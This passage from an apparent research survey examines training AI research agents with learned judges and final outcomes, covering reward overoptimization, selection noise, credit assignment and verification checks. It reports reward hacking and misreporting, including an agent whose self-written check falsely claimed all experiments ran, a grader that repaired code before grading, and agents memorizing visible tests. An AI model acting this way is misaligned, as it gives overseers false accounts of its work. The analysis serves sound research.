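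In a further test, Tang and colleagues showed judges the same pair of records twice, in opposite orders. The judges usually chose the same record both times if one ended in a correct answer and the other in a wrong one. But when both answers were correct and only the notes differed in quality, they tended to favour whichever record came first. This result is more worrying for open-ended research because the judges apparently relied heavily on the outcome, which nobody knows halfway through a project.

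Adding short topic labels to the notes made the judges more accurate, and Lee and colleagues found that their search judge did better with a running summary than with the full history. The amount of text is therefore part of the problem, but a summary can leave out the mistake that matters. All these benchmarks tested models from early 2026 or before, and newer models may handle longer records.

### A changing agent

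A judge can also become less accurate when records stay the same length but the agent's work changes. Chen and Pan studied this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) with Scale-RAE, a model that can both generate and interpret images. They used GRPO to train it to produce images that it would judge to match the prompt. The score measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" when it assessed the match. In one version, they froze the judge so training changed only the generator.

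An outside panel of three models that predict human preferences between images provided a check on the frozen judge's scores. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the panel's was 0.76 at first, where 1 would mean that they put the images in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. The correlation fell to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. The judge's scores rose during training while the panel's fell. The generator's score on GenEval, a separate test of whether images contain what the prompt asks for, also fell by 7.6 points from 49.5. The images still looked normal but departed from their prompts. For example, a cat turned from the window towards the viewer, and a white truck became a van.

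The frozen judge did not change during training. Chen and Pan tested it on pairs of good and bad images they had prepared beforehand, and its score for ranking the good images higher stayed at 0.812, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who rechecked the judge only on those images would have found nothing wrong. When the judge instead shared its trainable weights with the generator, training changed both, and the score fell to 0.630.

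Some of the lost correlation may be a statistical effect. Once a generator produces mostly high-scoring images, the scores vary less, which lowers the correlation. But this can't explain the lower GenEval results. Reinforcement learning alone can't explain them either, because training on a different internal score, which measured how well the model could remove noise from its own images, changed GenEval by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

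Chen and Pan found that retraining the judge on the generator's new images, with the judge's own verdicts as the labels, restored some of its agreement with the panel, but only temporarily. Over five rounds of 2,000 training steps, the highest agreement in a round fell from 0.50 to 0.19. A judge that overrates a misleading image will also label it as good, so retraining on that label confirms the mistake.

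Other researchers have found that a judge can improve along with the policy it scores if the new labels come from a separate source. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi repeatedly retrained a reward model on new preference labels for the current policy's replies. Over-optimization tended to decrease with each round, although the gains became smaller. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), Cui, Yuan and colleagues updated a step judge during training by checking whether the policy's final answers to math and programming problems were correct. They report that the updated judge became more accurate as training continued, while a fixed judge became less accurate.

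Two other results suggest that the source of the labels is decisive. Fan and colleagues trained a judge on 800 of their human-labelled attempts, and its accuracy on the steps of the other 200 rose from 55.3 to 74.6 per cent. In the image experiments, a model trained with a locked judge and no outside scores ended at 44.9 on GenEval. When the panel's score replaced the judge's for one image in sixteen, the model ended at 54.4, well above its score before training.

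A judge and an agent can probably improve together if outside labels arrive quickly enough to keep up with the agent's changes. Such labels are easy to get for mathematics problems with known answers, but in the 48-hour project, each one requires a full-scale run. If a trainer compared 64 projects on the same task and checked one in sixteen, it would need four full-scale runs before each update.

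The experiments with images are only a rough guide to research. Generating an image involves no tools or experimental results that could contradict the judge, while a research agent's logs and error rates might expose some false claims. The image judge also came from the same model as the generator and may have shared its blind spots, which developers can try to avoid by choosing an unrelated model. The panel also consists of learned models, so the correlations measure agreement between models rather than accuracy. Finally, the generator was learning to raise the judge's scores, so the experiments don't show how quickly a judge would lose accuracy if the work only became unfamiliar, as it might when developers replace the agent with a newer one.

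Research projects will probably show the same direction of change, but the numbers may differ. Suppose developers test a judge on projects by an agent that runs simple experiments and reports them plainly. If a later version of the agent runs more elaborate experiments and writes more confidently, the old test results no longer show how well the judge will do, even though the judge has not changed.

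### Choosing the highest score

Selection can make scores misleading even if the judge and the agent stay the same. Suppose an agent can pursue only one of 100 research ideas and picks the one the judge scores highest. The ideas' true quality Q is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is S = Q + E, where the error E is independent of Q and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

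The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √(1 + σ²). The expected quality for a given score is that score divided by 1 + σ², so the winner's expected quality is 2.51/√(1 + σ²).

| Judge's error (σ) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
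|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

When the judge is noisier, the winner scores higher but its true quality is lower. At σ = 2, error makes up four-fifths of the winning score of 5.61, so anyone who took that score at face value would expect far too much from the full-scale run.

Noise of this kind removes much of the benefit of selection, but for any σ the winner's expected quality is still above 0, the expected quality of an idea picked at random. Considering more ideas still helps, but slowly. With σ = 2, going from 100 ideas to 10,000 raises the winner's expected quality to 1.72, slightly less than it would be if the judge's error were halved to σ = 1 with only 100 ideas.

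In a long project, the overestimates accumulate. Suppose an agent chooses among four options at each of 40 steps, with σ = 1, and the gains add up. The scores will show a total gain of about 58, but the true gain will be about 29, half as much.

Systematic error can make selection worse than a random choice. Suppose that 10 of the 100 ideas share a defect that lowers their true quality by 3 but raises their score by a net 5. For example, they might exploit a peculiarity of the miniature network. With σ = 1, the highest-scoring idea almost always has the defect, and its expected quality is about −1.9, compared with −0.3 for an idea chosen at random.

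A larger pool is more likely to include an idea with the defect. If one idea in a hundred has it on average, a pool of four includes at least one about 4 per cent of the time, and a pool of 100 does so about 63 per cent of the time.

A score's errors can also be independent of quality but occasionally very large. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In a large enough pool, the top-scoring idea almost certainly has an extreme error, and its expected quality falls back towards the average. Selecting by score is then no better than picking at random, even though the winning score is extremely high. It is worse than random if the fault that inflates the score also damages the work, as when a bug lets test images leak into the training data.

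*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this case. It proves that if a reward's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original model, even when training penalizes large departures from that model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, relaxing the penalty lets usefulness keep rising. The reward models measured in the paper were consistent with light tails, but they scored text. Scores for experiments may have heavier-tailed error, because a coding mistake can produce an absurdly good number.

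The errors of actual judges fall between harmless noise and systematic error. Wang and colleagues had several judges choose among four attempts by the same agent on a separate test of software calls. Random selection scored 49.3 per cent, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5 per cent. The strongest judge, which had picked the better record in 70 per cent of their earlier pairs, scored 55.1 per cent, achieving about half of the possible gain. A judge that had barely beaten chance on the pairs scored 49.4 per cent, about the same as random selection.

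The same judges were also biased towards activity. When a question needed no tools, they often penalized a direct answer and preferred an agent that had made unnecessary calls. When a call failed, they tended to reward an agent for trying again, even if it repeated exactly the same request. A long project gives agents many opportunities to make such calls.

Fan and colleagues compared two ways to select from eight attempts at a question. They picked either the attempt with the most steps that the judge had labelled helpful or the one with the highest share of such steps. The share worked better with all five judges tested. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, accuracy was 45.3 per cent with the share and 37.7 per cent with the count. A count favours longer attempts, which may explain the difference. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 53, so the test apparently had 53 questions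 and the two methods differed by only two to four questions per judge.

### Training on the score

When developers use learned scores to select from a fixed agent's work, overrated ideas appear only as often as the agent happens to produce them. Training the agent on those scores makes such ideas more common, because the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluation. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's preferences. Then they optimized a language model's replies against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score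 rose at first and then fell.

To compare different amounts of optimization, they measured how far the new policy π had moved from the original policy π₀:

d = √D_KL(π ‖ π₀), where D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(x) − log π₀(x)]

The average E is over replies x that the new policy writes. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy often writes replies that the original would rarely have written. Choosing the best of n replies also in effect creates a new policy, whose divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d is about 0.8 for the best of 4 and 1.9 for the best of 100.

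Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for the best of n replies

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts it. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gold score has improved by 1.25. This corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. Beyond the peak, the gold score falls as the proxy score rises, and at d = 5 the improvement is gone. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

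The gold score improved more before declining when the proxy was larger or had more training data. Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward for divergence from the initial model. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from that model but didn't measurably improve the gold score, so it acted much like stopping the training earlier.

If the proxies' errors had been independent and normally distributed, like the noise in the 100 ideas, true quality would have risen roughly in proportion to d and never fallen. The curves do fall, so the errors must have been at least partly systematic or heavy-tailed. However, the gold evaluation was another learned model and the task was to write single replies, so the formulas don't predict where quality would peak for an agent in a 48-hour project.

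Later experiments support this pattern. Chen and Pan tracked their image generator with the same distance d and also tried penalizing divergence. Strong penalties protected image quality but prevented most of the learning. A weaker penalty allowed learning, but the panel's score fell by about three times the margin they had set as acceptable. Most of the misleading images were within the range that the original generator commonly produced, so a penalty on unusual outputs had little effect on them. A research agent could have the same problem if its most overrated reports looked ordinary.

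The outside panel was also vulnerable. When it scored one image in sixteen, GenEval reached 54.4 and the panel's own score rose by 0.12. When it scored every image and replaced the judge completely, its score rose by 1.39, but GenEval reached only 51.5. The panel was a useful check when it provided occasional corrections, but training directly on it raised its score much more than it improved the images.

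In tasks with several steps, how soon over-optimization begins depends on how the trainer combines the judge's scores as well as on the judge's quality. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems using a judge that scored each step. Training collapsed almost immediately when they added up the scores for future steps. It was much more stable when they used the lowest future score instead, because a model then can't make up for one bad step by adding several that the judge likes.

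The evidence on agents that use tools is less direct. When Lee and colleagues selected among proposed search steps, accuracy on one set of questions rose as the number of candidates increased to eight, then fell at sixteen, much like the curve for the best of n replies. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent could exploit the judges' preference for activity by padding its record with irrelevant tool calls, but they did not train an agent to test this. Agents can also change the length and direction of the whole project to suit the judge, which models writing single replies largely could not do.

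Gao and colleagues measured the gold score throughout optimization, so they could see where it peaked. Developers training a research agent can't do this. By the time a disappointing full-scale result arrives, the agent may have spent many updates learning to produce work that the judge overrates.

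## Learning from a single late result

A developer who doesn't trust the judge can train the agent on the final result alone. The agent is then no longer rewarded for pleasing the judge, but it learns slowly, because many groups of attempts produce no update and the others don't show which steps mattered.

### Groups that produce no update

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If the final result is only a pass or a fail, and each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability

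(1 − p)ᴳ + pᴳ

The table gives the results for groups of eight. The last column assumes that each attempt takes 24 hours on one graphics processor.

| Success rate | Groups with no update | Attempts per update, on average | Processor-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.8% | 8 | 190 |
| 1 in 15 | 58% | 19 | 450 |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 104 | 2,500 |

The middle row shows a research agent's success rate in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026). *ResearchGym* took five machine-learning papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, kept the data, evaluation code and baseline methods, and removed each paper's own method. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 then had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor to beat the baselines. It succeeded in 1 of 15 runs.

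Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 to 32 per cent, so the share of groups with no update could be anywhere between 5 and 99 per cent. The runs were also split across five tasks, with three runs on each, whereas GRPO compares attempts at a single task. If the agent solves one task a third of the time and never solves the other four, the overall rate is still 1 in 15, but on average 81 per cent of groups produce no update. Models newer than GPT-5 may succeed more often.

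A group with a single success produces an update, but a rather unreliable one. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the seven failures about −0.4, so any luck in the success has a large effect on the update. The one successful run in ResearchGym even beat the method that Garikaparthi and colleagues had removed. A trainer would strongly reinforce everything in that run, whether or not the agent could repeat the result.

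### One result for forty experiments

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit for a result. GRPO mostly leaves it unsolved, since it gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Over many attempts, GRPO should still reinforce good steps overall because they appear more often in successful attempts, but the other steps add a lot of noise.

Suppose each of the 40 experiments in the 48-hour project adds some amount to the final result, and these amounts vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A developer wants to know whether choosing option A over option B for experiment 7 improves the result by 1 on average. If the developer could measure experiment 7's contribution directly, 8 projects with each option would be enough to make the difference twice its standard error. If the developer can measure only the final results, the other 39 experiments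 also add noise, and the developer needs 320 projects with each option. The number of projects needed grows in proportion to the number of experiments per project.

One could use the same 640 projects to answer the same question about each of the other 39 experiments, as long as the agent varies its choices independently. Final results therefore contain information about single steps, but extracting it takes many projects.

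Training on only a few projects will reinforce a lot of irrelevant work. In ResearchGym, the agent's performance levelled off after about nine hours. A final score would apply equally to the first nine hours and the remaining 15, although little of the later work improved the result.

A final score also doesn't distinguish a bad idea from a technical fault. *T1* describes a training run in which 98.3 per cent of the agents' attempts to summarize their own history failed because the summaries didn't fit the available space. The agents repeated work they had forgotten, and the average attempt at a task grew from 22 turns to 30. Rewards arrived as usual and gave no indication of the cause.

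### The cost of waiting

Developers can run many attempts in parallel, but they have to make updates one at a time, because each update should use attempts by a recent version of the policy. The main training run in *T1* reached its best result after 110 updates of about an hour each, or less than five days in total. If each update required a two-day research project followed by a three-day full-scale run, 110 updates would take 550 days.

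A trainer can save time by starting new projects before the old results arrive. The agent then learns from work done by outdated versions of itself, and the longer the delay, the more outdated they are. The T1 run allowed a lag of one update, or about an hour.

Another way to save time is to stop waiting for the slowest attempts. The T1 researchers started 560 attempts for each update, used the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of tasks, so the agent had less opportunity to learn from those tasks. In research, the same shortcut would favour questions with quick answers.

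### Partial credit at the end

The calculation for groups with no update assumes that all failures receive the same score. *T1*, from Tencent and several universities, instead sets the reward to P/20, where P is the number of checks that the result passed. Many of its command-line tasks were too hard for the 122-billion-parameter model, so a pass-or-fail reward would nearly always have been zero.

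The reward is based on the number of checks passed rather than the share because harder tasks have more checks, each meant to represent a roughly equal amount of work. An attempt that passes 10 of 20 checks therefore earns 0.5, while one that passes 2 of 4 earns 0.1. The reward still comes only once, at the end, with no shaping terms. A critic predicts the reward from the work so far, but its prediction serves only as a baseline.

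On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, an earlier run with pass-or-fail rewards raised the success rate from 43.8 to at most 47.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the same base model without reinforcement learning had reached 49.4 per cent. The run with partial credit started from the fine-tuned model and reached 64.0 per cent. The two runs also differed in their training tasks and starting models, and only the second run's critic was trained in advance. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

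Counting checks also made attempts longer. In pilot runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, attempts kept growing as the agent tried to pass more checks. In the main run, their length about doubled and then levelled off.

The researchers tried GRPO with the same partial credit, and the model solved 46 of the 89 tasks after both 10 and 20 updates. The main run, which used a critic instead of group comparisons, solved about 50 after 10 updates. The researchers attribute the difference partly to groups in which all attempts earn the same reward. Such ties can occur even with partial credit, because half of the training tasks have about four checks or fewer. However, the GRPO trial was short, at 20 updates.

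The critic's accuracy turned out not to be enough. The researchers measured it by explained variance:

1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return)

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always guesses the same value scores 0. A negative score means that subtracting the critic's predictions makes the updates noisier. In the pilot runs, training the critic faster brought the score above zero after 30 updates instead of 50, but the agent's average reward didn't improve.

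This result makes sense, because a baseline doesn't change what the reward measures. If almost every attempt at a hard task earns zero, a critic can learn to predict zero accurately, but the agent still won't learn which failures came closest to succeeding. Similarly, a critic for research projects could correctly predict that nearly every ambitious project will fail without helping an agent make one succeed. A good critic may still be useful. In the main run, the critic's explained variance was between 0.71 and 0.86, and the largest late improvements came when it was near the top of that range.

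The 48-hour project already has a form of partial credit because it ends in an error rate, which will rarely be the same for two unsuccessful designs. For a project that should end in an explanation, a developer would have to write checks for partial credit before knowing the answer. The developer could check whether the code runs and whether the agent reproduced earlier results, but a project could pass both checks and discover nothing.

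### Whether the difficulty is fundamental

Learning from final results could be slow because the results contain too little information or because current training methods waste it. A theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) points to the second cause, at least under certain conditions.

Suppose a developer has n past attempts by an old policy π₀. Each has H steps, and the developer knows only its total reward, a number between 0 and 1 that is the sum of unknown rewards for the steps. The developer also has a set 𝓡 of possible reward functions that includes the true one. From this set, the developer picks the function r̂ whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, as measured by squared error. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every policy π:

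|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √( C(π, π₀) · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

J(π) is the policy's true average total reward, J_r̂(π) is the average predicted from the fitted step rewards, and c is a constant. The coverage term C(π, π₀) is the largest ratio of how often the new policy π takes a given action in a given state to how often the old policy π₀ does. If the new policy takes some action in some state five times as often as the old one, C is at least 5.

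The theorem gives an upper limit on how much the developer loses by seeing only totals. If coverage stays the same, the developer needs 4³ = 64 times as many attempts to keep the same guarantee with four times as many steps. The number of attempts needed grows as a fixed power of H, the number of steps. If it grew exponentially, collecting enough data would soon be impossible.

An exponential increase had seemed likely because each recorded result belongs to a whole attempt. Suppose an agent chooses between two options at each of 40 steps. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. The new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the first option at any single step, but 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) times as likely to take it at all 40. Jia and colleagues prove that the single-step ratio is the one that matters. They conclude that if step-by-step feedback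 works better in practice, the reason is probably a weakness in the algorithms.

The developer in this theorem learns from old records. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that also has to decide what to try next. The number of attempts their algorithm needs again grows with H³, and also with coverability, which measures how much the situations that different policies lead to vary. When coverability is low, learning from totals takes at most about H times as many attempts as in the best comparable guarantee for step rewards.

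But the same paper proves that learning from totals is sometimes exponentially harder than learning from per-step rewards. It constructs two-step problems whose reward function depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts an agent needs grows roughly with d² if it sees a reward for each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the total. With only the total, the task is as hard as searching for a narrow peak on an otherwise flat surface, where nearly every attempt gives the same result. This is consistent with the first guarantee because coverability can itself be exponentially large.

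Chen and colleagues also show that an agent can get stuck permanently if it fits a reward function to past results and then uses that function to guide exploration. For example, a research agent's early projects might combine a promising kind of network with unsuitable training settings. The fitted rewards would then steer the agent away from such networks, and no later project would correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by acting on the most optimistic explanation that still fits the results reasonably well, but finding that explanation takes too much computation in general.

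In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims that supervising chains of reasoning creates a gap of order n/log n, and links the gap to a condition called chain non-redundancy. If n is the number of steps and the gap is the ratio of training examples needed without this supervision to those needed with it, supervision would reduce the number needed by a factor of about 11 for 40 steps and 145 for 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors.

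On that reading, the claim doesn't conflict with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. n/log n grows more slowly than n, and their theorem allows a loss that grows polynomially with the number of steps. A conflict would require an exponential gap in a problem with good coverage. The two results may also concern different kinds of learning, because a model can see the right steps in a written chain of reasoning, while a step reward only rates the steps the model took.

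### Step scores hidden in final rewards

Final rewards sometimes act as step rewards without any change to the training method. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove this for a common version of GRPO that gives every token in a group the same weight and makes one update per batch. When several attempts begin with the same tokens, each one pushes the probability of that beginning up or down according to its own advantage. The combined effect is the same as giving the beginning a step reward equal to those attempts' average final reward. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate like the one in *PRInTS*, but it comes from attempts the trainer already runs.

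In an example from Sullivan and Koller, six attempts earn rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. The third, fourth and fifth attempts begin in the same way. Their average reward is 0.33, below the group's 0.42, and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the six rewards gives their shared beginning an advantage of −0.22. Training counts this advantage once for each of the three attempts, so the beginning becomes less likely even though it led to the best result. A bold research idea that fails twice and succeeds once could become less likely in the same way. Sullivan and Koller propose dividing each token's effect by the number of attempts that share it. In tests of two small models on mathematics, the modified method scored higher than ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons.

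They also counted how often such shared beginnings occur. A model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 6,700 groups of six attempts at mathematics problems, and only 12 had no overlap. However, a single shared token counts as overlap, and the attempts were at most 4,096 tokens long.

Attempts at a research project would diverge much sooner relative to their length. If two attempts choose the same next token 99 per cent of the time, they have less than a 1 per cent chance of still being identical after 500 tokens. Even two agents that run the same experiment will usually get slightly different logs. The hidden step reward would therefore cover little more than the opening lines of the plan, unless the developer started several continuations from the same point, which takes a lot of compute. The step reward also doesn't help with groups that produce no update, because if all eight attempts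 fail, every shared beginning has an average reward of zero too.

Training on outcomes can also teach a separate model to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers that read a finished attempt, reason about it in writing, label each step as right or wrong, and predict whether the attempt succeeded. The reward depended only on whether the prediction of success or failure was correct. Training on 3,200 examples raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution or recognize that there is none.

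The method worked less well on agents' attempts. On AgentProcessBench, the same model's accuracy at finding the first harmful step rose from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 17.2 points on one of the four sets of tasks and lost 3.2 on another.

An inequality in the paper helps to explain the difference:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the amount of information, in bits, that the verifier's written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y. R is what the model has worked out before it starts to reason. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome D at that point. The second depends on Pₑ, the share of outcomes that the verifier gets wrong, and is large when it makes many mistakes. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even with all the correct step labels.

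Suppose both outcomes are equally likely before the verifier reasons, so the first term is 1 bit. If the verifier then gets 10 per cent of outcomes wrong, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the step labels nearly determine whether the answer is right, so the third term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But if the outcome would still be uncertain at odds of 80 to 20 given all the step labels, the third term is 0.72 bits. The right side is then below zero, so the reasoning may contain no information about the steps.

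Research is closer to the second case. An agent can carry out every experiment correctly and still fail because the idea doesn't work. It can also make a mistake that doesn't affect the final design. Even in AgentProcessBench's much simpler attempts, most steps in one set of failures were helpful. A verifier trained only on research outcomes could therefore learn which topics or report styles tend to succeed and still judge experiments poorly.

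### Coverage in research

The theorem of Jia and colleagues is also much weaker for research agents. A language model chooses its next action from its record of the work so far. If the state is this complete record, the state at step 40 contains all 39 earlier choices. The coverage ratio for that single step then equals the ratio for the whole attempt, which was 2⁴⁰ in the example with two options.

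A developer can avoid this by using a shorter description of the state, such as the current design and its error rate. The theorem then applies if nothing else in the history affects the rewards or what happens next. That assumption may be reasonable for a well-understood design problem. In open-ended research, an odd result from experiment 3 may become important only after experiment 30, and it can't be given credit if the developer left it out of the description.

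A deeper problem is that research agents should try things that earlier agents didn't, and the theorem guarantees nothing when they do. If the new policy takes an action the old one never took, the coverage ratio is infinite. The fitted reward function will still score the action, but that score is a guess based on other actions.

The conditions are easiest to meet when projects resemble one another and final tests take little compute, as when an agent tunes the training settings of small networks thousands of times. Better algorithms might make final results sufficient there. There is much less reason to expect this for an agent that spends 48 hours on an unfamiliar kind of network and then gets one full-scale result. The developer would have too few results to tell how much each of 40 experiments contributed, and those results would come mostly from projects unlike the new one.

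## How far the final check can be trusted in open-ended research

A trainer who relies on final results also has to assume that they are right. The full-scale run in the 48-hour project can give a misleading result, even though it comes last and from outside the agent. Some of the test images might also appear in the training data, or the error rate might be a poor measure of how well the network will work in actual use.

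### What a final check needs

A final check should be independent of the policy it judges. Even a check written in simple code can fail this requirement. In one attempt at a problem from *Into the Unknown*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launch program. It then wrote a second program to confirm that everything had run. This program took its list of experiments from the first one, so it reported that all 41 were complete.

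A separate evaluator can also lose its independence. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team had a model grade software that other models had written. The grader sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests.

A check can also pass bad work because it covers too little, as when a lenient answer checker in mathematics training accepts wrong answers. It can fail good work by demanding things the task never mentioned. The Qwen Team found programming tasks whose tests examined unrelated functions or required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. Such faults were much more common in tasks that a model never solved than in those it usually solved. When every attempt in a group fails, the test may therefore be at fault.

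Finally, a check has to remain accurate when people or training methods select for high scores. Suppose a developer runs 100 projects that produce equally good designs, each with a true error rate of 5 per cent, and measures each design on 10,000 images. Each measurement has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. If the measurement errors are independent and the developer keeps the design with the lowest measured error rate, luck alone makes that design look about 0.55 points better than it is, on average. The developer needs to test it on new images to find out how good it is.

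The table lists the main kinds of check, roughly in order of how hard it is to pass them with a false claim.

| Check | What passing establishes | How a false or worthless result can still pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | The statement doesn't express the intended claim, or nobody needs it | Translating the argument into formal language |
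| Hidden tests | The result works on the tested cases | Other cases fail, or developers have reused the tests too often | Writing tests that resemble real use |
| Physical experiment or replication | The effect appeared under the tested conditions | Someone misreads the measurement, or the result is luck | Equipment and waiting time |
| Expert judgement | Someone who knows the question finds the work convincing | The expert misses a fault | Days of an expert's time |
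| Peer review | A few reviewers find the paper good enough | Reviewers miss a fault, or the developer submits many papers | Reviewers' time |

The order resembles the ladder of Ding and colleagues, which places physical measurements just below executable tests. Higher-ranked checks often cover less. For example, a proof checker can confirm a precise statement, while an expert can also judge whether it was worth proving.

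### Formal proof

Ding and colleagues describe agents that write proofs for proof assistants such as Lean. Some of these agents also propose the conjectures they try to prove.

Suppose an agent writes two mathematics manuscripts, and only one includes a proof that Lean has accepted. Readers of that manuscript can concentrate on checking whether the definitions and the theorem express its claim. Readers of the other have to check the whole argument, because a single mistaken step can invalidate it.

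Checking the statement can still be difficult. Suppose an agent formally proves that every network with properties A and B learns quickly. If no network can have both properties, the theorem is true but useless. Lean will accept the proof because it contains no error. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or interesting, so a developer who rewards an agent for each accepted proof may get many trivial theorems.

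### Hidden tests

Most research results have no formal proof, but developers can often test them on cases the agent hasn't seen. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) examined how much such hidden tests reveal about large programs. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

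For each task, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests. It could run these tests as often as its budget allowed and revise the program after each run. Each visible test covered one feature, and the hidden tests combined these features in ways the specification required. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests checked whether the program could join two tables and whether it could group rows, while a hidden test required both in one query. A reference program passed both sets of tests for every task, so it was possible to pass both.

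Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of about 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden scores with each of the three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. Less capable models generally had larger gaps.

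The gap also grew with the size of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points in tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. However, the fitted trend explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

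More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as agents continued working. An agent that fixes one failed test at a time can reach a perfect visible score without making the parts work together.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That is clearly right in some cases, such as when an agent's "compiler" memorized the visible tests instead of compiling programs. But an agent can also pass the feature tests honestly and then fail because large systems are hard to design. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, but it matters less when training rewards visible tests, since both kinds of program earn almost full reward.

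The 48-hour project has the same weakness. Several changes may each improve the miniature when the agent tests them separately, but they may interfere with one another in the full-size network. The full-scale run can reveal this, as long as developers don't repeatedly use the same test images to choose between designs.

### Physical experiments and replication

An agent can't make a chemical reaction succeed by writing a persuasive report, but someone still has to interpret the measurements. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified the materials in its samples. The experiments were real, but the claimed success depended on those identifications.

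Replication can reveal such mistakes, as well as results that were due to luck. Rerunning the same code with different random numbers tests only for luck, because it repeats any bug in the code. A second team that builds the method from its description can find the bug, but may also introduce differences of its own. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier work, in which independent implementations of one idea could change its ranking.

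Published systems often come without the information others need to repeat their work. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 per cent had released code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems proposed, tested and revised ideas without human help. In seven of these, the check only reran the work mechanically. A stronger check was claimed for the eighth, but without outside confirmation. The ninth had external validation, but it predates agents built on language models. The counts for these nine are approximate, because two people who classified the systems separately agreed less on autonomy than on whether code had been released.

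Replication also takes time. Suppose full-scale results vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and a new design appears to lower the error rate by 0.2 points. Engineers would need eight runs of each design for a 0.2-point difference to be twice its standard error. At three days per run, this takes 48 days on one computing cluster, or three days on 16 clusters.

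Extra equipment can't shorten every experiment. Testing whether a battery survives 1,000 four-hour charging cycles takes 167 days. A laboratory can charge the battery faster, but then it is measuring a proxy for normal use.

### Expert judgement

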